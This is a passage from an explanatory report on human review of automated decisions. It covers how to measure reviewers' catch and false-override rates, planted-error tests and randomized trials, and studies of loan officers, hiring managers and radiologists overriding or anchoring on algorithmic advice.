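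A high override rate doesn't show that a reviewer catches errors either. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who saw an algorithm's risk scores and release recommendations. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than chance. The judges who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so counting overrides would not have identified them.

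### Decisions with no observed outcome

Calculating c and f requires knowing which outputs were wrong. Lenders learn whether applicants repay only by lending to them, and employers see only the work of candidates they hire. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

| Software recommends | Officer decides | What the lender learns later |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Grant | Whether the applicant repaid. A default suggests an error that the officer missed |
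| Grant | Refuse | Nothing. This could be a catch or a false override |
| Refuse | Grant | Whether the applicant repaid. Repayment suggests a catch, and default a false override |
| Refuse | Refuse | Nothing. The refusal could be correct, or an error that the officer missed |

The lender can thus judge the officer's overrides of refusals, but it cannot tell how many wrongful refusals the officer let stand. Even the outcomes it can see are imperfect evidence, since a sound borrower can lose a job and then default.

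Data from Michigan's unemployment agency show how hard such figures are to interpret. The agency's MiDAS system accused people of fraud and began seizing their tax refunds and wages without any human involvement. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reports that a later audit found 93% of those accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of accusations in cases a human had reviewed. The reviewers probably helped, but the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, and the figures do not show how much real fraud the reviewers dismissed.

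### Planted errors

The most direct way to measure a catch rate is to plant errors. A lender can add applications with known answers to the officer's queue, attach wrong outputs to some of them, and count how many the officer corrects. The queue also needs known cases with correct outputs, because an officer who reversed everything would catch every planted error. The lender must remove the test cases before sending any letters.

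*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts this kind of test with a checklist for Article 14 of the EU AI Act. An auditor with a checklist can quickly confirm that overseers have been trained and have a stop button, but those overseers may still miss errors. Testing them on the job addresses this, but it costs much more and may need repeating whenever the system or the staff changes. It also requires an agreed right answer, which may not exist if the question is whether an output was fair.

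Small tests give only rough estimates of a reviewer's catch rate. An officer who catches 9 of 30 planted errors has a measured catch rate of 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 49%.

The proportion of planted errors also matters, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory study in which people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half the trials, 16% when they appeared in a tenth, and 30% when they appeared in a hundredth. A test in which half the outputs are wrong will therefore overstate the share of errors a loan officer catches in a real queue where 8% are wrong. The effect also makes the break-even problem worse. As a system improves, reviewers need a higher ratio of catches to false overrides, but they are likely to catch a smaller share of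 the errors.

Planting errors can also change how people search. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to find a letter T among L shapes, with a T in only 10% of the ordinary trials. Students found more of the ordinary Ts when the researchers added extra trials with known targets and feedback. When students had to look for two letters, the improvement depended on how often each letter appeared in the extra trials. If a lender plants only errors about repaid debts, its officers could get better at catching those errors but no better at catching others, such as a misread salary.

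Airports have for years tested screeners with planted errors. Software adds fake weapons to X-ray images of passengers' bags, records whether the screener notices, and then reveals the test. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* describes researchers adding cases with known cancers to radiologists' normal workload, and no radiologist reported noticing the additions. Planted errors also work for testing people who supervise AI agents. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants overseeing a coding agent resolved 27.8% of planted defects in one round and 51.4% in the next.

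Researchers can sometimes use accidental errors to measure whether reviewers catch mistakes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), one of the works in Colorado's footnote on human involvement, studied child-welfare call workers after a glitch caused some risk scores to display wrongly. The workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. Such accidents involve real cases and stakes, but researchers cannot choose which errors occur or how many.

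### Randomized trials

In a randomized trial, the human decides some cases with the software's output and others without it, and chance determines which. This avoids part of the problem of missing outcomes.

Suppose officers see the score for 1,000 randomly chosen applicants and grant 700 loans, of which 650 are repaid and 50 default. For another 1,000 applicants they see no score and grant 700 loans, of which 630 are repaid and 70 default. Nobody knows how many applicants in each group would have repaid, but random assignment makes that number, G, about the same in both. With the score, officers made 50 bad loans and wrongly refused G − 650 people. Without it, they made 70 bad loans and wrongly refused G − 630. G cancels when one total is subtracted from the other, so the lender can tell that officers made about 40 fewer errors with the score, even though neither total is known.

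*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that used this logic. A judge deciding whether to require cash bail saw an algorithm's recommendation in a random subset of cases. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it, and in about 24% when the judge had. Most of the agreement would therefore have happened anyway, which supports the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's complaint that agreement does not prove influence. The recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy.

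The trial tests whether the software helps the human, but the legal grades depend on whether the human improves on the software. Testing that directly would require letting the software decide some cases alone, which courts and lenders may not be free to do. Ben-Michael and colleagues instead calculate upper and lower limits for how the software would have performed alone, and find that it would tend to do worse than the judge.

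That seems to conflict with the mid-Atlantic study, in which most judges did worse than the algorithm, but the tools, courts and comparisons differed. The Dane County algorithm recommended cash bail in over a third of cases, while the judge, deciding without the algorithm, imposed it in a quarter. Some of the algorithm's errors may therefore come more from a harsh cut-off than from ranking defendants poorly. In the mid-Atlantic study, Angelova and colleagues removed this difference in harshness by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate.

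### Later outcomes

Angelova and colleagues had no randomized trial, but the court assigned judges to cases nearly at random. Some judges release more people than others, and the people a lenient judge releases show how similar defendants might have behaved if a stricter judge had not detained them. The researchers extrapolated from those outcomes to estimate what would have happened under the algorithm. They found that overrides raised pretrial misconduct (missed court dates or new arrests) by 2.4 percentage points on average.

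A large lender could do something similar if it assigned applications to officers at random. The method would cover real decisions over a long period and could identify the few officers whose overrides improve decisions. But it needs many cases and a single clear goal, such as repayment. It also cannot show whether an officer opened the application or guessed well.

### What pooled experiments show

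Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. Vaccaro et al. expressed the differences in performance as Hedges' g, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

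Combinations of humans and AI beat humans alone by 0.64, but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better in each experiment, the human or the AI. The shortfall was 0.27 in tasks that required choosing among fixed options, as a loan officer does. The combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone where the AI was better than the human, and 0.46 better than the human alone where the human was better.

People made the final decision in more than 95% of these systems. A reviewer who accepts every output scores as well as the AI alone, so automation bias, which leads reviewers to miss errors, cannot by itself explain the losses. In yes-or-no decisions, a combination can do worse than the AI only if the reviewer overrides more correct outputs than wrong ones.

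One of the pooled studies shows that adding people to an AI can lower or raise its accuracy. The AI alone was 73% accurate both at detecting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On the birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI.

The 2024 analysis is partly dated because it mostly covers systems older than today's generative AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the analysis found no overall gain or loss among the studies from 2022–23. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyzed the studies in the 2024 analysis and found that most never told participants whether their decisions had been right. It also found tentative evidence that the studies that did tell them had better results.

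In October 2026, the same team reported a much larger analysis of generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covering 1,955 results from 420 papers. Humans working with AI again did better than humans alone, by 0.53, but again did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. Results also varied widely between experiments in both analyses, so neither average predicts how a particular lender's officers will do.

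### What the error count leaves out

A lender or legislator might want a human involved in a decision for reasons other than accuracy. Crootof and colleagues identify nine roles for that person, which could apply to a loan officer as follows.

| Role | What the officer contributes |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Fixes errors and bias, and adjusts for unusual circumstances |
| Resilience | Takes over or stops the software when it malfunctions |
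| Justificatory | Gives the applicant reasons for the decision |
| Dignitary | Treats the applicant as a person instead of a data record |
| Accountability | Bears responsibility for the decision |
| Stand-in | Serves as proof that the lender has done something about automation |
| Friction | Slows the process down |
| Warm body | Keeps a job that the software might replace |
| Interface | Helps the applicant deal with the system |

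The catch rate and false-override rate cover only part of the corrective role. They treat every error alike, so they would not show whether an officer fixes mistakes for one ethnic group and overlooks them for another. They can also understate resilience. Suppose an officer notices that the software has started counting every repaid debt and shuts it down. The officer may have corrected only three applications before the shutdown but prevented thousands of later errors.

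Accountability depends on some of the same conditions as error-catching. Crootof and colleagues argue that a human can fairly bear responsibility if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. An officer who lacks these may be what other scholars call a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for a system they could not control. The argument from dignity depends less on performance. In its strongest version, an applicant is owed a human decision-maker even if that person makes more mistakes than the software.

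A lender could defend the officer in the 1,000-loan example on such grounds, but it should then say openly that the officer reversed 46 correct decisions, and that any good applicants in those cases lost a loan the software would have granted.

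## Authority to overrule the system, in lending and hiring

All the laws compared earlier mention authority over the outcome. This authority matters because a clerk who must send whatever letter the software produces has a catch rate of zero, however many mistakes they notice. Letting the clerk change the letter allows both catches and false overrides. Researchers have studied how bankers, recruiters and hiring managers use this power, in some cases over many thousands of decisions.

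### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, tested whether people with full authority would stop a biased system from discriminating. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the design and main results in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Their longer report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), adds detailed figures and interviews.

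The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. For the simulated job, each applicant added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. For the simulated loan, each received 100 tokens, which an investment turned into 300, and decided how many to repay. The average applicant solved 61 sums and repaid 108 tokens.

The team used these results to train two kinds of recommendation system. The "fair" system received an applicant's age, education, income and "interview" score, which came from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The "generic" system also received gender and nationality, and it strongly favored men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

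In the summer of 2023, 1,411 HR and banking professionals each picked one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to. About a third had the fair system's advice, a third had the generic system's, and a third had none. All of them saw the same applicant characteristics as the generic system and earned more if the people they picked did well. The researchers told those with advice which system it came from, and warned those with the generic system that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

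The professionals picked the recommended applicant only about 55% of the time, even when the system graded the two applicants far apart. Choosing at random would have matched the recommendation 50% of the time. They followed the generic system as often as the fair one, despite the warning, and afterwards rated both systems as equally fair.

The advice did not improve their results either:

| | Lending: tokens repaid on a loan of 100 | Hiring: sums solved |
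|---|---|---|
| No AI: the professionals' picks | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Fair AI: the professionals' picks | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| Fair AI: the system's picks | 114.9 | 61.2 |
| Generic AI: the professionals' picks | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| Generic AI: the system's picks | 119.8 | 64.8 |

Without AI, the professionals did no better than chance. They would have earned more by always following either system, though the gap may be overstated because the team did not test its models on a separate group of applicants.

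These earnings were a side result. The experiment measures discrimination, not general accuracy, and doesn't report a catch rate or a false-override rate. It can show that a group of people favored men or Germans, but not how well they would find a repaid debt that the software had counted.

### Whose preferences drove the overrides

Before seeing any applicants, 51% of the professionals said they preferred men and 60% said they preferred Germans, although Italians tended to prefer Italians. But when they chose without AI, they tended to favor women and Germans.

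The fair system removed the preference for women. The generic system pushed choices toward men and Germans, but the two write-ups differ on the size of the effect. The conference paper reports that the preference for women became discrimination against them. The longer report's detailed analysis finds that reversal among male professionals and a weaker effect among female professionals. In both accounts, a system changed who got the job or the loan even though people followed its advice only slightly more often than chance.

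Professionals who had stated a stronger preference for women or Italians also chose them more often, and this link was about as strong with either system as with none. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair system partly to suit their own discriminatory preferences. But the professionals may instead have paid little attention to the advice and chosen much as they would have without it. An early Commission account, EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024), says they "largely ignored AI advice". On either reading, fair software did not lead to fair decisions, because the people with the final say still had their own preferences.

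The researchers then interviewed 13 of the professionals. Most did not know whether their employer had any organized way to prevent discrimination, particularly by AI. They generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted company strategy. One German banker said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Several thought they were better than software at judging a person's circumstances, and especially soft qualities such as how someone came across in an interview. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right.

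A bank can therefore give its staff formal authority to override the system while its policies and targets discourage them from using it. The interviews are too few to show how common this is, but they suggest that a job description is weak evidence of how much authority a reviewer has in practice.

### Biased advice about equally good candidates

People followed biased advice much more closely in a University of Washington experiment. Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), asked 528 people to screen résumés for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. The candidates were all men. The researchers matched their work histories for quality and used names and club memberships to signal whether each man was white, Black, Hispanic or Asian.

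Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI advice or neutral advice. When the simulated AI favored one group, they favored it too, up to 90% of the time. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, a trade-press report, says the 90% figure comes from the severe condition, in which the AI recommended only one group. People followed the bias whether it matched common racial stereotypes or contradicted them, and previous hiring experience made no difference. The recommendations swayed even some participants who had a low opinion of them.

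The 90% and the Joint Research Centre's 55% are not directly comparable, because they measure different things. Differences between the tasks probably also explain part of the gap. The Italian and German professionals saw applicants with different incomes and education, and already had opinions about what mattered. Wilson's participants had little time to choose between closely matched candidates, so following the AI was an easy way to break a tie.

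It is also hard to call any one of those choices an error. If two candidates are equally good, picking the recommended one is reasonable, and the discrimination appears only when someone counts the choices across many jobs. Authority over individual cases is therefore a poor defense against this kind of bias, and a manager who watches only the monthly totals would be more likely to notice it.

The researchers found that participants who took an implicit association test before screening the résumés were 13% more likely to pick candidates who went against the stereotype. The test uses reaction times to measure unconscious associations. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) suggests that companies could include such tests in hiring training. But Aylin Caliskan, one of the researchers, said there that she did not want to place all the responsibility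 on the people using AI.

There is also evidence that recruiters can make hiring fairer. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, compared candidate lists from recruiters, from AI and from the two together. The recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than the AI's, and more human deliberation led to fairer results. These findings concern fairness rather than candidate quality, but they are evidence against the idea that people can only copy or worsen a system's bias.

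### Managers who overruled a hiring test

To judge whether overrides improve decisions, researchers need to know how the chosen people later performed. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) uses such data from 15 companies hiring for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-center work. The companies introduced an online test that rated applicants green (best), yellow or red (worst). They encouraged managers to consider the rating but let them hire whomever they liked.

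The median worker in these jobs stayed only 99 days, including several weeks of paid training, so the researchers used length of stay as their main measure of a good hire. Workers whom managers hired with the help of the test stayed about 25% longer than those hired without it.

The researchers then looked at what happened when managers went against the test. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant and left a green one unhired, or hired a red applicant and left a yellow or green one unhired. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made, but some made far more than others. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, those whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6% less time.

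Companies sometimes hired applicants a month or more after a manager had passed them over, so the study also compares how long they stayed with the tenure of those chosen ahead of them. Greens passed over for a red applicant stayed about 14% longer than the red hires, and yellows passed over for a red stayed about 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer than the yellow hires, but that estimate is imprecise.

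At the six companies with data on output per hour, the researchers found no sign that exceptions brought in more productive workers, which might have been a reasonable ground for a manager to accept shorter stays.

The companies did not assign discretion at random. The data also do not include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases in which the green applicants turned the job down. The result held when the researchers looked only at pools with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this is less likely. Hoffman and colleagues also warn that a manager's judgment may be worth more for skilled or complex jobs, or where the manager goes on to work with the person hired.

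### Why private information matters

Hoffman and colleagues explain their result with a model of a manager who knows something the test does not. Let a be an applicant's value to the company and b be anything else that draws the manager to them, such as a shared hobby or a mistaken impression. The manager wants to hire the people with the highest

U = (1 − k)a + kb,

where k runs from 0, for a manager who cares only about a, to 1, for one who cares only about b. The manager can't see a directly, but an interview gives a noisy signal of it, s = a + ε, where ε is random error.

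A manager with k = 0 should combine the interview with the test. If μ is the average value of applicants with a given color, the best estimate of this applicant's value is

μ + w(s − μ),

where w is a weight between 0 and 1 that rises with the reliability of the interview.

Among workers who had left, greens had stayed 12 days longer than yellows on average. Suppose a yellow applicant interviews so well that the manager expects them to stay 40 days longer than a typical yellow, while the green applicant's interview is average. If w, the weight the interview deserves, is 0.5, the interview adds 20 days to the yellow applicant's expected stay, and the manager should hire them. If w is 0.25, it adds only 10 days, and the manager should hire the green applicant. A manager who believes interviews deserve a weight of 0.5 when they deserve 0.25 will make the exception even without prejudice, and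 the company will on average be worse off.

The managers who made the most exceptions had worse hires. If managers had made exceptions only when they had good private information, those hires should have been the best, so bias or overconfidence must have driven at least some of the exceptions. Managers may still have known something useful, but on average their mistakes outweighed it.

The model also helps explain the Joint Research Centre's result. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately limited their systems to information the professionals could see too. The professionals held no interviews and made no phone calls, so they could improve on the system only by reading the same few facts better, which people are rarely good at. Miao Liu compared loan officers with a machine-learning benchmark on more than 30,000 loans from a Chinese small-business lender. According to a later summary by Chen,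 Cheng and colleagues, the machine-learning model did better partly because the officers used fewer of the available facts.

### Giving lenders more discretion

Few studies vary people's authority to overrule the system. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, did so in an experiment with 428 suppliers that sold to business customers on credit. These suppliers relied heavily on Credit2B, a company whose software scores each customer and recommends a credit limit. The researchers randomly gave half of the suppliers an on-screen slider for raising or lowering the recommended limit, and told them to use it to "incorporate your expertise and private information". The other suppliers saw the same recommendations without the slider.

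Suppliers without the slider could still extend more or less credit than the software recommended, so the experiment compares more discretion with less. Departures from the recommended limits grew 18% more among suppliers with the slider, which moved credit from some customers to others but did not lend more overall.

On average, the suppliers with the slider did better on their customers' later payments and credit scores. The improvement in credit risk came only from very opaque customers, private companies with no public financial statements and no social media accounts. The slider made no detectable difference for publicly listed companies or for private ones with a social media presence. We would expect this pattern if useful overrides come from private information. A supplier that has dealt with a small workshop for years may know things about it that aren't in any database, but is less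 likely to know more than the software about a company that publishes its accounts.

The suppliers also made large adjustments for customers that several of them were competing to win. For those customers, the slider led to worse credit risk but also to a larger increase in later sales. An auditor who counted only late payments would call these overrides mistakes, but a supplier might accept some late payments in return for more orders. The error rate therefore depends on what the business is trying to achieve, and software trained to predict late payment covers only part of that.

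The experiment was short and covered a special kind of credit. One of the researchers, Anna Costello, sat on Credit2B's advisory board. Still, random assignment makes the experiment stronger evidence about authority than a comparison between people who choose to override and people who don't.

### Loan officers who approve what the software refuses

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied loan officers who overruled their software far more often. A lender in Zhejiang, China, let AI alone decide on small-business loans from 2021 to mid-2023. When regulators capped interest rates, the software could no longer charge risky borrowers more, and it began refusing so many applicants that the company stopped growing as it wanted. The company then brought in loan officers to make the final decisions. Each officer receives the AI's recommendation, meets online for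 about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee handling the application, and then sets the terms or refuses the loan.

The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the loans that officers approved in 2024, so the officers were clearly not rubber-stamping its output. The researchers compared the profit from each officer's decision with the estimated profit from following the AI's recommendation. The officers' decisions were better in 52% of cases, but they earned less on average, by about 0.5% of the amount lent, because the bad decisions lost more than the good ones gained.

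The results varied widely between loans, and the officers' written comments help explain why. Officers added more value when they wrote longer comments, or when they recorded facts such as how the borrower's supply chain worked, whether family members would help with repayment, or the reason for a lawsuit. The software already used more than 20,000 variables, but the reason for a lawsuit might come up only in conversation.

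Officers' incentives could reduce the value they added. They added less when they had a personal connection to the borrower or to the colleague handling the application, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and at the end of the day on Fridays, when they might have been trying to meet a weekly target. In July 2024, the company began explicitly counting defaults in officers' evaluations. After that, personal connections did less harm and soft information helped more, but the pressure of falling behind colleagues did not ease.

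Chen and colleagues could study only loans that officers approved, so the data leave out good applicants whom officers refused against the AI's advice. The comparison also needs an assumption about what the company would have earned on money it did not lend, though a different assumption did not change the study's conclusions about what helps and harms officers' decisions. The links with comments and connections are correlations, and officers may write more about stronger applicants.

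A randomized experiment in car lending also points to incentives. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, found that loans underwritten by an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit than loans underwritten by humans and had a 6.8% lower default rate. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the algorithm did better on risky and complex loans and where an underwriter's interests were likely to conflict with the lender's. The underwriters worked in place of the algorithm and did not review its decisions, so the result does not measure overrides. But an underwriter who underprices a loan to win the deal would have the same motive when reviewing an algorithm's decision.

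### The cost of disagreeing

Reviewers are also less likely to overrule the software when disagreeing takes more trouble. Costello's suppliers departed from the software more once a slider made it easy. In the Joint Research Centre experiment, rejecting the advice took one click and required no reason. A bank officer may have to write a justification, persuade a manager, and take the blame if the borrower defaults, whereas agreeing with the software usually requires none of this. An officer who is fairly sure that a refusal is wrong may therefore still let it stand.

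Encouragement can help offset this. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu, an information systems researcher at Arizona State University. Loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically. They presumably had the same authority either way, so the gain probably came from how they used it.

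Making disagreement as easy as possible may be a mistake, though. The hiring managers who made the most exceptions had worse hires, and a small obstacle might have stopped them from acting on some of their weaker hunches. Asking reviewers to state what they know that the system doesn't could discourage guesses while still allowing overrides based on real information. The Chinese officers' comments fit this idea, but nobody there tested a requirement to write them. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that organizations give people a way to justify overrides and that they monitor overrides for bias.

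### Where banks put the authority

Banks often give some staff more authority than others. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a case study by the German research institute HIIG, describes a common traffic-light system. The software approves green applications and refuses red ones. Yellow applications, where the recommendation is unclear, go to risk analysts, who review the finances and make the final decision. Most of these systems follow fixed if-then rules and do not learn from data.

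Front-desk staff meet the applicant and can see the credit score, but they have no power to decide clear cases. So the person most likely to learn something the system lacks often cannot act on it. One business adviser, René Stephan, recalled parents on parental leave, whose income had presumably dropped temporarily. "I'd never have thought that we could offer them a mortgage," he said. He spoke to a caseworker, who found the situation understandable and told him to process the application manually.

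Analysts who receive only the yellow files don't see the errors that the software makes with high confidence. In the earlier example of 1,000 loan decisions, 16 of the 80 errors were of this kind and would be marked green or red. If an applicant got a red light because of a debt they had already repaid, no analyst would see the file unless someone at the front desk heard about the repayment and knew whom to call.

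HIIG found that some bank employees didn't know whether their system used fixed rules or AI, or what its limits were. It warns that such staff may accept recommendations uncritically or question them too much. The case study is based on interviews and does not report how the manually approved loans turned out, so it shows how staff can overrule the system to approve a loan but not how often that is the right decision.

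### What authority can do by itself

The person who spots an error does not need the authority to correct it, as long as they can reach someone who does. Stephan could not approve the mortgage himself, but it was enough that he could reach someone who could. For catching errors, Colorado's privacy rules, which accept the power to influence an outcome, seem more sensible than California's stricter test, provided that staff can reach the decision-maker and do not suffer for doing so.

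Authority is not enough, however. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre experiment could reject any recommendation, but they did not prevent the generic system's discrimination or earn more than people without AI. The hiring managers and the Chinese loan officers used their authority often, and their results were probably worse on average than if they had followed the system more closely. In the slider experiment, extra discretion reduced credit risk only for customers about whom the software had little information.

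The loan officer's power to grant the loan is useful because page three of the application shows that a debt was repaid, a fact the software got wrong. These studies give much less reason to expect an officer with the same power to catch errors when they see only the score.

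## Judging the evidence before seeing the output

An officer who opens the application can find the repaid debt, but what they read first may affect whether they do. If they have already seen a low score and a recommendation to refuse, they have a reason to look for problems and may stop at the first missed payment. Starting with the application lets them reach page three with no verdict in mind.

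Colorado's unadopted August 2026 draft, Standard 1, would have counted a judgment recorded before the output appeared toward human involvement. In the same draft, the Colorado Department of Law asked whether the decision-maker saw the primary evidence "or only the ADMT output".

Radiology offers the best test of these two conditions. Radiologists see the image whatever the AI does, so researchers can keep access to the evidence constant and vary when the AI's opinion appears. Researchers can also ask a panel of specialists for the right answer, which avoids the lender's problem of missing outcomes.

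### Why the second opinion should be independent

People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. Seeing an AI's output first can also affect where they look for evidence. A radiologist, for example, looks hard at the spot the AI has marked and perhaps less hard elsewhere. In both cases the reviewer starts to make the same mistakes as the software, and so cannot correct them.

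Suppose an AI and a radiologist each miss 20 of every 100 cancers. If their misses are unrelated, the radiologist overlooks only a fifth of the 20 cancers that the AI missed, so four escape both. More generally, let m be the miss rate of each and ρ the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. The share of cancers that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m).

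Dividing this by m gives the share of the AI's misses that the radiologist also misses. The rest are catches, so the radiologist's catch rate for missed cancers is

c = (1 − m)(1 − ρ).

| Correlation between misses | Cancers that both miss, per 100 | Radiologist's catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12 | 40% |
| 1 | 20 | 0% |

The radiologist finds 80 of every 100 cancers in every row, but at a correlation of 0.5 the second reading loses half its value.

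Independence also means that more healthy patients are flagged by at least one reader. If two readers each wrongly flag 10 of every 100 healthy patients, at least one of them will flag 19 when their mistakes are unrelated, compared with 14 or 15 when their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5. Independent readers also disagree more often, so a clinic needs a good way to settle disagreements.

Having the radiologist read the image before seeing the AI's output cannot eliminate the correlation between their errors. Both use the same image, and a faint tumor is hard for either to detect. Reading first affects only the part of the correlation that comes from having seen the AI's answer.

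### Wrong suggestions with the mammogram on the screen

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a rating that the researchers presented as an AI system's. The first ten of these ratings were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

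| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is the catch rate, the share of wrong suggestions that the radiologists corrected. Even the most experienced corrected fewer than half, although all the radiologists had the image, the training to read it and the freedom to choose another rating. When the suggested rating was too high, the inexperienced radiologists followed it much more than the very experienced ones did.

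If these percentages held across the 40 test mammograms, a reader who accepted every suggestion would have got 28 right. The inexperienced readers would have got about 25, the moderately experienced about 26, and the very experienced 28 or 29. By this estimate, only the very experienced readers did any better than they would have by accepting every suggestion.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, warns against applying the figures directly to practice because the AI was simulated. The AI's high error rate, 12 in 40, is another reason for caution. The radiologists also never read the mammograms without a suggestion, so nobody knows how many of the 12 they would have rated correctly on their own.

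A 2025 study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, provides that missing comparison. Nine readers examined 20 scans of brain arteries with and without AI marks for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall). Some marks were false alarms on harmless variations. Inexperienced readers rated the scans with these false alarms as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. The groups were small, but the images were the same each time, so the AI marks are the most likely reason for the change.

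### Reading before or after the AI

Unlike those two experiments, *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) varied whether people judged the evidence before seeing the AI's output. In it, 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. The AI gave its confidence that each finding was present and flagged any finding at 60% or above. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's results with the X-ray. The other eight had to enter a provisional diagnosis before seeing them, and could then revise it.

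| | AI shown with the X-ray | AI shown after a provisional diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis matched the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Reported a finding that the AI flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Catch rate, for findings on which experts usually agree | 62% | 66% |
| False-override rate, for the same findings | 4% | 6% |
| Images for which the radiologist found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |
| Median time per image | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |

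The 60% threshold allows a test of anchoring, because findings at 59% and 61% confidence rest on almost the same evidence but only the latter gets a red triangle. Fogliato and colleagues estimate that the triangle raised the chance of a radiologist reporting the finding by 24 percentage points when it was visible from the start, and by about half as much, 11 points, when it appeared after the radiologist's initial reading.

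Anchoring was weaker for more urgent findings. When the AI flagged something that would need immediate care, the two groups reported it about equally often (67% and 65%). For less urgent findings, the rates were 76% and 65%. The researchers suggest that the radiologists put more effort into the urgent findings.

Reading first raised the catch rate by four points but also raised the false-override rate by two. The AI's overall error rate was 6%, or 60 errors in 1,000 findings. If the same catch and override rates applied to those 1,000 findings, radiologists who saw the AI from the start would correct about 37 errors and introduce about 38. Those who read first would correct about 40 but introduce about 56. On these figures, reading first reduces total errors only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. That threshold is very rough, because the groups were too small to establish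 differences of two or four points. Still, reading first, like review in general, becomes harder to justify as the AI improves.

The extra false overrides came from radiologists ignoring correct advice from the AI. Those who made their diagnoses before seeing the AI's output changed only 70 of 10,560 afterward, or about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with it. At the end, they still disagreed with the AI on 11% of findings. Since the AI was right on 94% of findings and these radiologists on 90%, the AI must have been right in about two-thirds of those disagreements.

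The radiologists who read first may have been unwilling to reopen an answer they had committed to. They were also less likely to say they would ask a colleague for a second opinion. When they reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted one 9% of the time, compared with 22% for radiologists who had seen the AI's output from the start. Disagreement is most useful when it makes someone look again, and the radiologists with more independent opinions did so less often.

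The task was also somewhat artificial. The radiologists had a single image and no medical history for each dog, and they knew their answers would not affect the dog's treatment.

### Combining two opinions

A reviewer who has formed an independent opinion still has to combine it with the software's output. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 227 professional radiologists do this. The study first circulated in 2023 and used CheXpert, a chest X-ray model from 2019.

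The radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays. They sometimes also received the AI's estimates, the patient's clinical history, or both. Five chest specialists supplied the reference answers.

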